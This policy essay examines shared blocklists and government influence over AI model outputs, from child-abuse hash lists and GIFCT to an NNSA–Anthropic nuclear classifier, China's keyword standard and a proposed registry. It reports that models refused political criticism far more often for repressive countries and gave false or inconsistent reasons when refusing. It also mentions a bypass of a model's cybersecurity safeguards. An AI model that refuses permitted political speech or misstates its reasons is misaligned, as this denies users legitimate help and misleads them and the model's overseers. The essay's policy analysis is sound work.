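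Staff at NCMEC, the US national child-safety organisation, review an item at least three times before adding it to its list. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* puts the list at more than 12.1 million fingerprints, shared with 78 companies. The two totals shouldn't be added together because the IWF also distributes fingerprints through NCMEC's platform, according to the IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*.

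NCMEC also commissioned an outside audit of its list, the first of its kind. Nine moderators from Concentrix, a company that moderates content for other firms, reviewed each of 538,922 images and videos twice (Concentrix, 2024). They found problems with 59, or about one in 9,100. Fifty didn't meet the US legal definition, five were cartoons, two were videos that wouldn't play, and in two the moderators couldn't tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 in less than five business days.

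This is a very low error rate, but the moderators worked fast. They completed 1,077,844 reviews in eight weeks, spending 40 to 65% of their working time on them. If they worked eight-hour days, each review took about four to six seconds, and 60% of the items were videos. A moderator could spot an obvious mistake in that time but could rarely settle a doubtful age. NCMEC says Concentrix did the audit for free. The audit doesn't cover anything added since 2023.

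### Fingerprints that victims make themselves

StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, lets adults who fear that someone will share an intimate picture of them create the entry themselves. Their device computes the picture's fingerprint, so the picture never leaves the device. By November 2025 people were using StopNCII to protect 2 million images, almost twice as many as a year earlier, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). Bluesky was among the platforms that joined that year.

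NCMEC offers a similar service, Take It Down, for pictures of people taken before they were 18. It is separate from the US law of the same name. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 submissions, covering over 273,000 images and videos.

Nobody at StopNCII looks at a picture before its fingerprint goes on the list. This protects the person in it, but it also means someone could submit an embarrassing but lawful photograph of a politician. According to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Marks Major Milestone in the Fight Against Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, a platform that finds a match then decides whether the picture breaks its own rules. An AI operator that blocked every match automatically would lose this safeguard.

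### Terrorist material

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its member companies add entries to a shared database. According to GIFCT (2025), the database held about 2.3 million fingerprints of 408,000 distinct images, videos and documents at the end of 2024. GIFCT had 33 members at the time, and seven more joined in 2025.

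The criteria for adding an entry have widened. The database originally covered only images and videos from groups on the UN's sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. In 2019 GIFCT added recordings that attackers make of their own violence, and it later added manifestos and branded propaganda. About 91% of the entries are labelled by type of behaviour, and three quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorism. Judging whether a clip glorifies terrorism is much harder than judging whether a picture shows child abuse, because a recruiter, a journalist and a historian may all post the same clip. GIFCT acknowledges in its *FAQs* that no definition of terrorism is universally agreed, and says its criteria reflect broad agreement among members.

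The review is also weaker, because GIFCT doesn't keep the original material and relies on members to check what they submit. Other members can record whether they agree with an entry, but only about 2% of entries had any such feedback. Nearly all of it was favourable, but that is weak evidence about the other 98%. The company that submitted an entry may also delete the original under its own retention rules, which makes the entry hard to check again. GIFCT tells people with questions about specific content to contact its members, so someone whose documentary is removed from five services may have to complain to all five.

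GIFCT argues in its defence that an entry doesn't remove anything automatically. Each company decides what to do with a match. A working group led by terrorism researchers has reviewed the database, and GIFCT promised in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* to implement the group's recommendations on transparency and accuracy during 2025.

| List | Who adds entries | Test | Review before adding | Size | Users |
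|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWF | Its assessors | Criminal under UK law | Human assessment, with quality checks | 3.2 million fingerprints | 54 subscribing members |
| NCMEC | Its staff | Child sexual abuse material | At least three human reviews | 12.1 million fingerprints | 78 companies |
| StopNCII | The person concerned | An intimate image they want to protect | None by StopNCII | 2 million images | Participating platforms |
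| GIFCT | Member companies | Shared criteria for terrorist material | By the submitting company | 2.3 million fingerprints of 408,000 items | 24 named services connected or connecting |

The GIFCT figures are for the end of 2024, and the others are for late 2025.

### Dangerous DNA

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem. They use software to compare the genetic sequences customers send with sequences from dangerous organisms such as the smallpox virus. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, screen orders against a shared database that draws on governments' lists of controlled pathogens and toxins. A regulator usually decides that an organism is dangerous, and biologists then have to work out which of its genes matter. Many of the genes don't, because dangerous bacteria share ordinary genes with harmless ones. Screening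 companies use different databases and rules, so no single list exists.

An order that matches the list may still be filled. A specialist can examine the sequence and ask who the customer is and why they need it, since a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to buy part of a listed virus. An AI operator could review requests from verified laboratories in the same way, which would help with the harmless biology requests that models often refuse. Reviewing requests from anonymous users would be much harder.

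### What AI companies do with the lists

AI developers have joined several of these bodies. Stability AI joined the IWF in 2024, IWF (2024) announced, and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs joined in March 2025, according to IWF (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere also joined that year, as IWF's *How We Work With Companies* reports. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists Anthropic among its own new members. But membership alone doesn't show that a company uses a particular list. The companies and bodies have described these uses:

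| Developer | List | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thorn's library, OpenAI's own list and Take It Down | Uploaded images |
| Amazon | A database of known child-abuse images, not named | Training data |
| Runway | Fingerprint matching, source not named | Training data |
| Stability AI, Black Forest Labs | Access to the IWF list | Not specified |
| Anthropic, Cohere | IWF membership | Not specified |

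OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that some people upload abuse images to ChatGPT and ask it to describe them, or use them in sexual role-play. If an image is already known, its fingerprint can stop the model from answering. OpenAI also checks image uploads in all its products against Take It Down's list, although customers who meet strict requirements can get an exemption.

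Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes screening training data with a combination of fingerprints, classifiers and a language model, so the video company doesn't depend on an image already being listed. Developers can also exclude whole categories of data. The Arc Institute, for example, left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data for its DNA model Evo 2.

A list of real abuse images can still produce mostly false matches, as happened at Amazon. In 2025 it scanned billions of items from the public web before training its models, and reported 1,098,047 possible abuse images and videos to NCMEC. After people reviewed the matches, Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley that only 4,376 were real. It retracted the other 99.6%. Amazon had intentionally used an "over-inclusive threshold", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse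 material in AI training data* (2026). The false matches were probably less than 0.1% of the items scanned, but real abuse images were even rarer.

Losing a million harmless pictures out of billions probably made little difference to the models, but the mistaken reports did more damage. In its annual report, NCMEC counts 1.1 million Amazon submissions among 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI, without mentioning that Amazon retracted nearly all of them. Stanford CIS had already explained that the scan looked for known images of real victims, so the reports weren't a count of AI-generated abuse. Amazon has people verify matches in its photo storage service, and it could have done the same before reporting matches in the training data.

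Fingerprints are much less useful for a model's outputs, because they match pictures that someone has already found, while a generator can make a new one each time. NCMEC has categorised more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated abuse since 2023, but fingerprinting all of them would not stop a model from generating new ones.

Removing child sexual abuse images from the training data isn't enough to stop a model from generating them. Thorn warns that a model can combine what it learns from harmless pictures of children with what it learns from adult pornography. Operators therefore also need classifiers and refusals. But OpenAI points out that US law prevents companies from testing their models by trying to make such images, even to improve the safeguards.

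A list of prompts may transfer to AI models better than a list of pictures, because a known prompt can identify a request even if the resulting picture would be new, although people can reword prompts. In 2025 companies shared 32,729 keywords and generative AI prompts through Lantern, an industry programme for exchanging warnings about child abuse, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*.

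DNA screening has the same weakness as image matching. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins. The new versions had different sequences but might still work, and screening software missed many of them. Even after developers updated the software, it missed about 3% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The researchers tested this only on computers, so it isn't known how many of these proteins would be dangerous.

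### One mistake on many services

In December 2008 the IWF listed the web address of a Wikipedia article about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German rock band Scorpions whose original cover showed a naked child. Several large British internet providers used the IWF's list, so many of their customers couldn't read the article or see the cover.

The block also affected the rest of Wikipedia. Some providers routed their customers' visits through a few shared servers to check them against the list, so huge numbers of people seemed to Wikipedia to come from the same addresses. Wikipedia couldn't tell vandals from everyone else, so it stopped people at those addresses from editing without an account.

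The IWF removed the entry after four days. It still considered the picture potentially illegal, but took into account its age and wide availability. The reviewers had identified the picture correctly, but they made the mistake of applying a legal test without asking whether blocking a well-known encyclopedia article would protect anyone.

The IWF now checks every web address on its list daily and removes any that no longer contain criminal material that same day. Such a check might have removed the dental surgery from Australia's blacklist. Listing exact addresses can still block too much of a legitimate website, although the IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists* says it never does. The Wikipedia entry was an exact address and had much wider effects.

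The legal scholar evelyn douek argued in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020) that when companies share decisions about what to remove, one body's mistake can spread to every service, and people can no longer avoid it by moving to a competitor. They may not know which body to complain to. GIFCT was one of her main examples. She saw child-abuse images as an easier case for cooperation, because there is much more agreement about what is illegal.

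A shared list gives small companies the work of dozens of trained assessors they couldn't hire themselves, and it means fewer people have to look at pictures of abuse. Corrections can also spread through a shared list. If all 78 companies that now use NCMEC's list had copied the 59 problem entries, there would have been 4,602 copies to remove. NCMEC could correct them all by changing its own list, but only if every company then updated its copy.

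### Trusted flaggers and the dispute over HateAid

Trusted flaggers under the EU's Digital Services Act send notices about particular items instead of keeping a common blocking list. To become one, an organisation applies to the regulator in its own country and must show that it has expertise in identifying illegal content, is independent of online platforms, and works carefully and objectively. Platforms must prioritise its notices and decide on them without undue delay, but they don't have to remove the items it flags. A platform that finds many of a flagger's notices inaccurate can send the evidence to the regulator, which may suspend the flagger while it investigates.

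National regulators have appointed several dozen such bodies, including child-protection hotlines, consumer groups and trade associations. Their accuracy is hard to judge. They must report each year how many notices they sent and what the platforms did, but removal doesn't prove that a notice was right, since a platform may take down a lawful post to avoid the trouble of arguing about it. There can also be too few notices to judge accuracy, as with Google's 28 notices.

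The duty applies to online platforms, so it may not cover ChatGPT, which the EU designated as a search engine. An operator could still choose to give expert bodies a fast channel.

HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, became a trusted flagger in June 2025. Critics object to giving priority to notices from an organisation that also campaigns for stricter platform rules and receives public money. They also worry that "illegal" covers too much, since insulting someone can be a crime in Germany. HateAid could correctly report a post as illegal under German law even though the US Constitution would protect it.

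On December 23, 2025, the US State Department announced visa bans on HateAid's two leaders, Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, and three other Europeans. The others included former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of trying to make American platforms suppress American viewpoints. HateAid's leaders called the bans an act of repression, and the German government objected to them.

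HateAid's supporters answer that a flagger can only report content and that the platform makes the decision. The user can then appeal, and a court can decide whether the post was legal. This is a good answer to the claim that HateAid itself censors people, but it is less convincing about indirect pressure, because a large platform that risks EU fines has a reason to agree with a body that a regulator has endorsed. Still, the visa bans aren't evidence that any of HateAid's notices were wrong, and neither side's argument is a substitute for reviewing the notices.

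The dispute gives AI operators a reason to limit an entry to the countries where the law supports it. If HateAid asked an operator to stop its chatbot from repeating an insult that is illegal in Germany, the operator could block the insult there without blocking it in the United States.

### When a shared list has earned trust

A shared list needs a narrow legal category, because reviewers can't apply a vague one consistently. It also needs trained people to assess entries, outsiders to audit them, and a way to remove mistakes. NCMEC's list comes closest to meeting these requirements, although someone whose picture is listed by mistake may never find out. The IWF has a similarly narrow category and careful reviewers, and in 2008 it took a Wikipedia page off its list within days of adding it. GIFCT's database has a broader category and much less evidence that its entries are correct, so companies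 should treat a match as a reason to review the material, not to block it.

Someone who submits their own intimate picture shouldn't have to show it to a reviewer first. A platform can block a match before checking it, as it can with an urgent claim about a false accusation.

A specialist body that wanted to add an entry about nerve agents could start with a narrow category, such as the chemicals listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a classifier would have to turn that category into decisions about millions of answers. An auditor who approved only the list of chemicals could miss that the classifier was blocking school chemistry. The auditor would therefore need to see blocked answers from each operator, and the body would have to narrow or withdraw the entry if too many were harmless.

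## Entries requested or required by governments

A specialist body can only ask an operator to add an entry, but an operator that refuses a government may face a fine, an investigation or a ban on releasing its next model. Governments also know things about weapons that no company does. So far they have influenced what AI models produce by sharing that knowledge, writing legal requirements and pressing companies informally.

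### A nuclear classifier built with US officials

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. In April 2024 it began working with Anthropic to find out whether the company's Claude models could help someone build such a weapon. A private company can't easily judge this alone, because much of the relevant information is secret. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that they had also developed a classifier to recognise worrying conversations about nuclear technology. Anthropic describes the work in these steps:

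1. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from Claude in a secure environment.
2. They then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish weapons development from nuclear energy, medicine and policy. They wrote it at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier.

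The artificial prompts meant that the NNSA didn't have to reveal secrets and Anthropic didn't have to hand over its users' conversations.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. About 73% of the prompts therefore concerned weapons. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports a little over 300 prompts in total, so only about 80 were harmless. By the rule of thumb for rare errors, a classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag almost 4% of harmless nuclear conversations.

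When Anthropic ran the classifier on real traffic, it found that the classifier had wrongly flagged people who were only discussing news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who were sending dangerous prompts without knowing it was running.

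Anthropic deployed the classifier and does not describe the NNSA as having any role in that decision. The company called the classifier an experimental addition that monitored a percentage of Claude's traffic for misuse. Monitoring alone does not add an entry to a list of forbidden outputs, although an operator could use the same classifier to block answers.

This way for officials to contribute has a lot to recommend it, because the company could read the indicators, test them and find their mistakes in real use. But the public can't do any of this, and the NNSA judged a test based on its own list. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. If they all used the same indicators, an outside check would become more important.

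### China's keyword libraries and question banks

China regulates chatbots much more directly. Its most detailed rules for their output are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since November 1, 2025. The standard lists 31 risks in training data and model output. Many would be familiar anywhere, such as discrimination, defamation and copyright infringement. Others are political, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and harming the national image. One item covers any other content that laws and regulations prohibit.

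CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, judged that the 2024 draft was mainly intended to stop AI from producing content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

The standard doesn't contain a list of forbidden words. Each company has to write its own, along with the questions for testing its model:

| What the company prepares | Minimum size | What it covers | Updates | Pass mark |
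|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 17 risks: eight under "socialist core values", nine kinds of discrimination | Weekly | None |
| Questions that test for risky answers | 2,000 | All 31 risks | Monthly | At least 90% of answers to a sample of 1,000 contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | The same 17 risks | Monthly | It refuses at least 95% of a sample of 300 |
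| Questions the model should answer | 500 | China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, among other subjects | Monthly | It refuses no more than 5% of a sample of 300 |

Companies can use keywords to filter training data and check users' prompts. If a model runs on a phone or other device, the company also has to check the model's answers with keywords or similar technology. The keyword library needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight "core values" risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums account for 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords, and a company can decide what the other 7,500 cover.

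The sizes and most of the pass marks are in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text repeats the 90% requirement and includes a rule that models must refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. The catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* lists the whole standard as recommended, which is a separate category from mandatory in China's system.

A company would still take a risk by ignoring the standard, which is meant to support the government's filing process, according to its introduction. Providers must file any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people with the authorities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 48 new services completed the filing in January and February 2026. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that regulators may take down a public service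 that hasn't been filed. It is less clear how strictly officials apply the standard. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* found that registration procedures were poorly formalised and kept changing, and CSET doubts that companies rushing to release new models will follow all the guidelines.

China limits how many test questions a model may refuse, a safeguard that the EU's highest court didn't provide when it upheld upload filters without naming an acceptable error rate. The limit discourages companies from avoiding risk by refusing to discuss China at all. But each company writes its own questions, so it can choose easy ones. The test also counts only refusals, so a model could pass by answering a question about 1989 without mentioning the massacre in Tiananmen Square.

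Leaving the wording to companies also makes the entries harder to challenge. No official has to put in writing that a particular name or event is forbidden, so there is no government decision for a user to dispute. Companies also have a reason to list too many words, since doing so mostly annoys users, while listing too few risks trouble with the regulator. The standard does require companies to accept complaints and set their own time limit for handling them.

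### Demands from Congress and Missouri

American officials have mostly used letters. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google's parent company, to ask whether the Biden administration had coerced AI companies into censorship or colluded with them. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* reported that he asked for five years of documents about restricting what goes into or comes out of AI models, including companies' internal discussions. Engadget called the demands subpoenas, but the announcement in the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* describes them as letters.

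The public has good reason to want an answer to Jordan's question, because a chatbot's reply doesn't show whether officials pressured the company. But an investigation this broad can also discourage useful cooperation. Its wording arguably covered Anthropic's early work with the NNSA, because that work involved officials and concerned dangerous output. A company might decide that advice about weapons isn't worth having if a hostile committee could obtain every email about it.

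The committee has also demanded documents about pressure from foreign governments. In March 2026 Jordan wrote to ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, to remind them that the committee's subpoenas covered their communications with the European Commission and EU countries (House Judiciary Committee, *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech*, 2026). By then, companies had produced thousands of documents.

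In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, objected to how chatbots responded when asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI put Donald Trump last, according to his office's announcement, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. Bailey considered this factually wrong because Trump had moved the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem and signed the Abraham Accords. He sent demand letters to Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, although the announcement doesn't say that Microsoft's Copilot ranked Trump last.

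Bailey's letters cited Missouri's law against deceptive business practices and mentioned that the companies might lose a federal protection from liability. He demanded records of how they select, curate or censor inputs, and an explanation of why the chatbots appeared to rank Trump low. He didn't ask the companies to forbid any output, but the easiest way for a company to satisfy him would have been to make its chatbot stop ranking presidents or rank Trump higher.

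A state can legitimately investigate a company that advertises a neutral chatbot and secretly instructs it to favour one party. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and an unwelcome ranking is poor evidence that the company committed fraud.

### Where US law draws the line

US officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it to change what it publishes, but the First Amendment bars them from threatening to punish it for refusing to suppress speech they couldn't lawfully ban themselves. Three Supreme Court cases illustrate this limit, and the oldest involved something much like a forbidden-output list.

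In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books and magazines it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission couldn't ban a book or prosecute anyone. But its notices reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the listed titles. One distributor stopped selling them. The Supreme Court ruled that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributor was technically free to ignore the notices.

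In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its support for gun rights. The US Supreme Court unanimously let the lawsuit proceed. Because the case was at an early stage, the Court assumed, without deciding, that the allegations were true. It asked whether someone could reasonably understand the regulator's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts can consider the official's tone, their power over the company, how the company understood the message, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

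Bailey's letters look weak under this test because he can enforce the consumer law he cited and he mentioned specific consequences. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* that having the power to enforce consumer law doesn't entitle him to use it to change how chatbots rank Trump. The NNSA's list of indicators looks very different, as nothing suggests that the agency threatened Anthropic.

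The third case, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), shows why victims of such pressure may not be able to sue. Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users argued that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and other subjects. Bailey's office was on the plaintiffs' side. The Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the officials. The plaintiffs hadn't shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own rules, had caused the restrictions on their posts, or that they were likely to face more restrictions. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

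A chatbot user would find it even harder to prove the connection than the owner of a deleted post, who at least knows that the post existed. A user who gets a refusal may not know whether it came from a government request, the company's own policy or an unintended effect of training. The company could sue more easily, but it may not want to. The legal scholar evelyn douek told Platformer that the formal rule doesn't matter if companies have political reasons to appease officials.

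### A release ban and a new filter

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from accessing two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

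On June 27 the government let some US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to MeriTalk. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added more safeguards. These included the cybersecurity classifier that wrongly flagged routine coding more often. Anthropic reported that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and called them extraordinarily strong. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user that a weaker model will answer instead, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

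None of this shows that officials specified the classifier, and stopping a model from helping hackers is a much better reason to intervene than defending a president's ranking. But Anthropic couldn't offer Fable 5 to its customers for almost three weeks, and it brought the model back with a wider filter. Officials who can keep a model from customers have little need to ask for an entry. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes critics' fear that the administration could use a licensing system to hold back models whose answers it considers "woke", though the events of June concerned hacking.

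### Refusals to criticise repressive governments

One government's restrictions might also affect answers in other countries. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this in March 2026 on ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board reviews Meta's content decisions and gets its money from a trust that Meta funded.

The researchers chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. They compared these with Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, which either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. In each place they picked four targets, such as a named leader and the government as a whole. For each target, they asked every model to write a critical protest flyer and a satirical limerick. They also asked three questions about whether the target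 was doing well or deserved support or protest, and made two requests involving violence. They ran every prompt five times on each model and got 13,524 usable responses.

They sent the prompts in English from Australia, through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services for software developers. They turned off the services' optional content filters and told the models to follow instructions exactly. The results therefore describe the underlying models, and the companies' own chatbots may answer differently.

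On average, the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places, though the size of the effect is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 27). The models refused 41% of the opinion questions for both groups, and more than 90% of the requests involving violence.

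Some of the explanations were false or at least inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to make a flyer against Turkey's president on the stated grounds that it wouldn't make one against "any political figure, regardless of country", but it made all five flyers the researchers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro's stated reason for refusing a flyer about the king of Thailand was that it couldn't violate the country's laws against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia.

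The Oversight Board couldn't establish why the refusal rates differed. The models may have absorbed patterns from their training data, companies may have restricted them deliberately, or safety training may have had this effect by accident. Another possible reason is that the flyer prompt said a protest was taking place in the country concerned, so the risk of prison for a protester in Riyadh might have led a model to refuse. Several refusals did mention people's safety, and models refused flyers more often than limericks. The Board worries about someone organising a protest in Brisbane against China or Saudi Arabia, but it didn't test that case.

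Taiwan doesn't fit the legal explanation either, because it has strong protections for free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Perhaps the models treat anything connected with China as sensitive. The study is good evidence that these models were more likely to refuse to help people criticise some repressive governments, but much weaker evidence that those governments' laws were the cause. The companies have also released newer models since.

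The uncertainty supports the Board's main recommendation, that companies disclose how they respond to government requests affecting a model's output, from training until after release. The Board also wants companies to publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights law, and to tell users when a legal restriction, company policy, formal request or informal pressure has affected an answer, naming the country and the restriction involved. OpenAI's public figures don't yet include a general count of government requests to remove content, so outsiders would struggle to rule out even deliberate restrictions.

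### The case for letting governments use a registry

Governments could put their safety entries in a registry that many operators have to consult, instead of meeting privately with one company at a time. Officials have knowledge that companies can't get elsewhere. NNSA staff work with nuclear secrets, so the agency could tell Anthropic which details matter for a weapon. If the agency had to repeat a year of testing with every company, small operators would probably wait longest, and some might never get help.

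A common list would also limit the damage that a careless operator can do. Other companies' caution doesn't help much if someone who wants instructions for a weapon can switch to Mistral Large 3, which answered nearly all the plainly harmful requests in the biology test described earlier. A registry could set a minimum for all companies, although it would have little effect on models that people download and run themselves.

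A formal procedure might also be better than what happens now. Governments already influence models, and a written request to a registry leaves a record that a phone call doesn't. But officials could use the registry for some requests and still make others by phone, so the law would have to require operators to publish the number and subject of requests made outside the registry.

### The case against it

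The meaning of "dangerous" can expand. The technology companies' shared terrorism database has grown well beyond the UN list it started with. China's standard puts terrorism and harming the national image in the same group of risks. Bailey treated a ranking of presidents as consumer fraud. These examples don't prove that a weapons registry would come to cover politics, but once operators have to obey a government list, adding a subject to it is much easier than creating a new list.

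Secret entries are also hard to challenge. The Australian dental surgery learned it was on the blacklist only because the list leaked, and *Murthy* shows that even people who suspect government pressure may be unable to prove it. Officials would often have a good reason to keep entries about weapons secret, so the registry couldn't solve this problem by publishing every entry.

Most serious hazards are subjects, not the individual items that the name "registry" suggests. The NNSA gave Anthropic indicators rather than a file to match, and Anthropic had to turn them into a classifier. If ten operators received the same indicators, they would build ten different classifiers, each with its own mistakes. If one of them blocked a physics student's homework, the agency and the operator could blame each other.

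The registry could reduce this problem by testing every classifier on the same questions. China's pair of question banks is a useful model, provided someone independent writes the questions. One bank would contain dangerous requests and the other harmless questions on the same subject. An operator would have to pass both, so it couldn't comply just by refusing to discuss nuclear physics.

Finally, one state's entry can restrict people who never voted for its government, depending partly on how the operator applies it. An output filter can check which country a user is in, but training changes the model for everyone. If an operator trained a model to avoid insulting the Thai king, users in Australia would get the same refusals. Social media companies have dealt with such laws by blocking a post only in the country concerned, and an operator could do the same with a filter.

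### Five safeguards

The objections are serious enough to rule out a registry that lets any ministry add any subject it considers harmful. They are weaker against a narrow registry with the following limits.

The legislature would name a closed set of permitted subjects, such as instructions for making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and only the legislature could add another. The law shouldn't include a catch-all for other illegal content like the one in China's standard. It wouldn't cover new hazards until the legislature voted to add them, but operators could block them voluntarily in the meantime.

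The agency would have to explain in writing what harm it expects, what is already available in a library, and why a narrower entry wouldn't be enough. The operator should get as much of this explanation as secrecy allows, and the public should get a summary. In June 2026, this would at least have given Anthropic a detailed position to answer.

Judges advised by scientists with security clearance should approve an entry before it takes effect, after hearing from an advocate for the users. Judges in this role can become too trusting of the government. The US surveillance court, which also works in secret, has approved the great majority of the government's applications, so the registry should publish how many requests the judges reject or narrow. In an emergency, an entry could take effect immediately and expire after 14 days unless the judges approved it.

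An entry should apply only to users in the country that requested it, so operators should enforce it with a filter, not through training. Another country could adopt the same entry after its own review. This resembles Apple's plan to use only fingerprints supplied from two jurisdictions, except that each country would decide for itself. Some people would get around the limit by disguising their location.

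Each entry should expire after a year unless the agency that requested it reapplies with evidence that it is still needed. The operator should supply figures on what the entry blocked and how much of that was harmless.

An operator's right to appeal a government's entry isn't worth much if that government can retaliate by delaying the operator's next model, so the law should also forbid retaliation and let the operator take evidence of it to court. Retaliation would be hard to prove, since officials can nearly always give another reason for a delay.

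### A weapons entry and an election entry

The US National Nuclear Security Administration might ask for an entry covering practical help with building a nuclear weapon. Six weeks before an election, another country's interior ministry might ask for one covering claims that voting machines in the capital changed people's votes.

| Safeguard | Nuclear weapon | Voting machines |
|---|---|---|
| Closed categories | In a permitted category | Not in one, so the registry rejects it |
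| Written reasons | Public summary, with technical details for the judges | Would rest largely on the ministry's own account of the machines |
| Independent approval | Scientists can check the danger and the wording | Judges would have to settle a political dispute before the vote |
| Territory | US users, until other countries adopt it | Users in that country, who most need to discuss the claim |
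| Expiry | One year, then a new review | Could end after the vote, when the damage may already be done |

The nuclear entry should probably pass, but the judges shouldn't accept the first version of the classifier without a trial on real traffic. Anthropic's classifier made no mistakes on harmless artificial prompts but then flagged people discussing the news. The judges could require a second check before the operator blocks an answer. Each year, the operator would tell the judges what share of the blocked answers were harmless, and an outside auditor could confirm that the filter hadn't spread to questions about power stations or arms control.

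The voting-machine entry would fail even if the claim were false. The ministry may have bought the machines and may answer to a candidate, which would give it an interest in what people believe about the machines. If someone later found a real fault, a chatbot that obeyed the entry might refuse to explain the fault. It might also refuse to help a journalist refute the claim, since a refutation has to repeat it.

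The case for entries about how to vote is stronger. If a chatbot tells people that the polls close at eight when they close at six, some will miss their chance to vote, and a later correction can't restore it. Election officials know the right time and can state it without taking a political side. But the operator can deal with this without a forbidden-output list, by giving the model the official voting hours and a link to the election office, then testing its answers. If the operator refuses to correct an error, officials can ask a court for an order against that particular false statement, as the German publisher did with Google. The publisher's order took almost four months, and a court would have to act within days to correct the error before the election.
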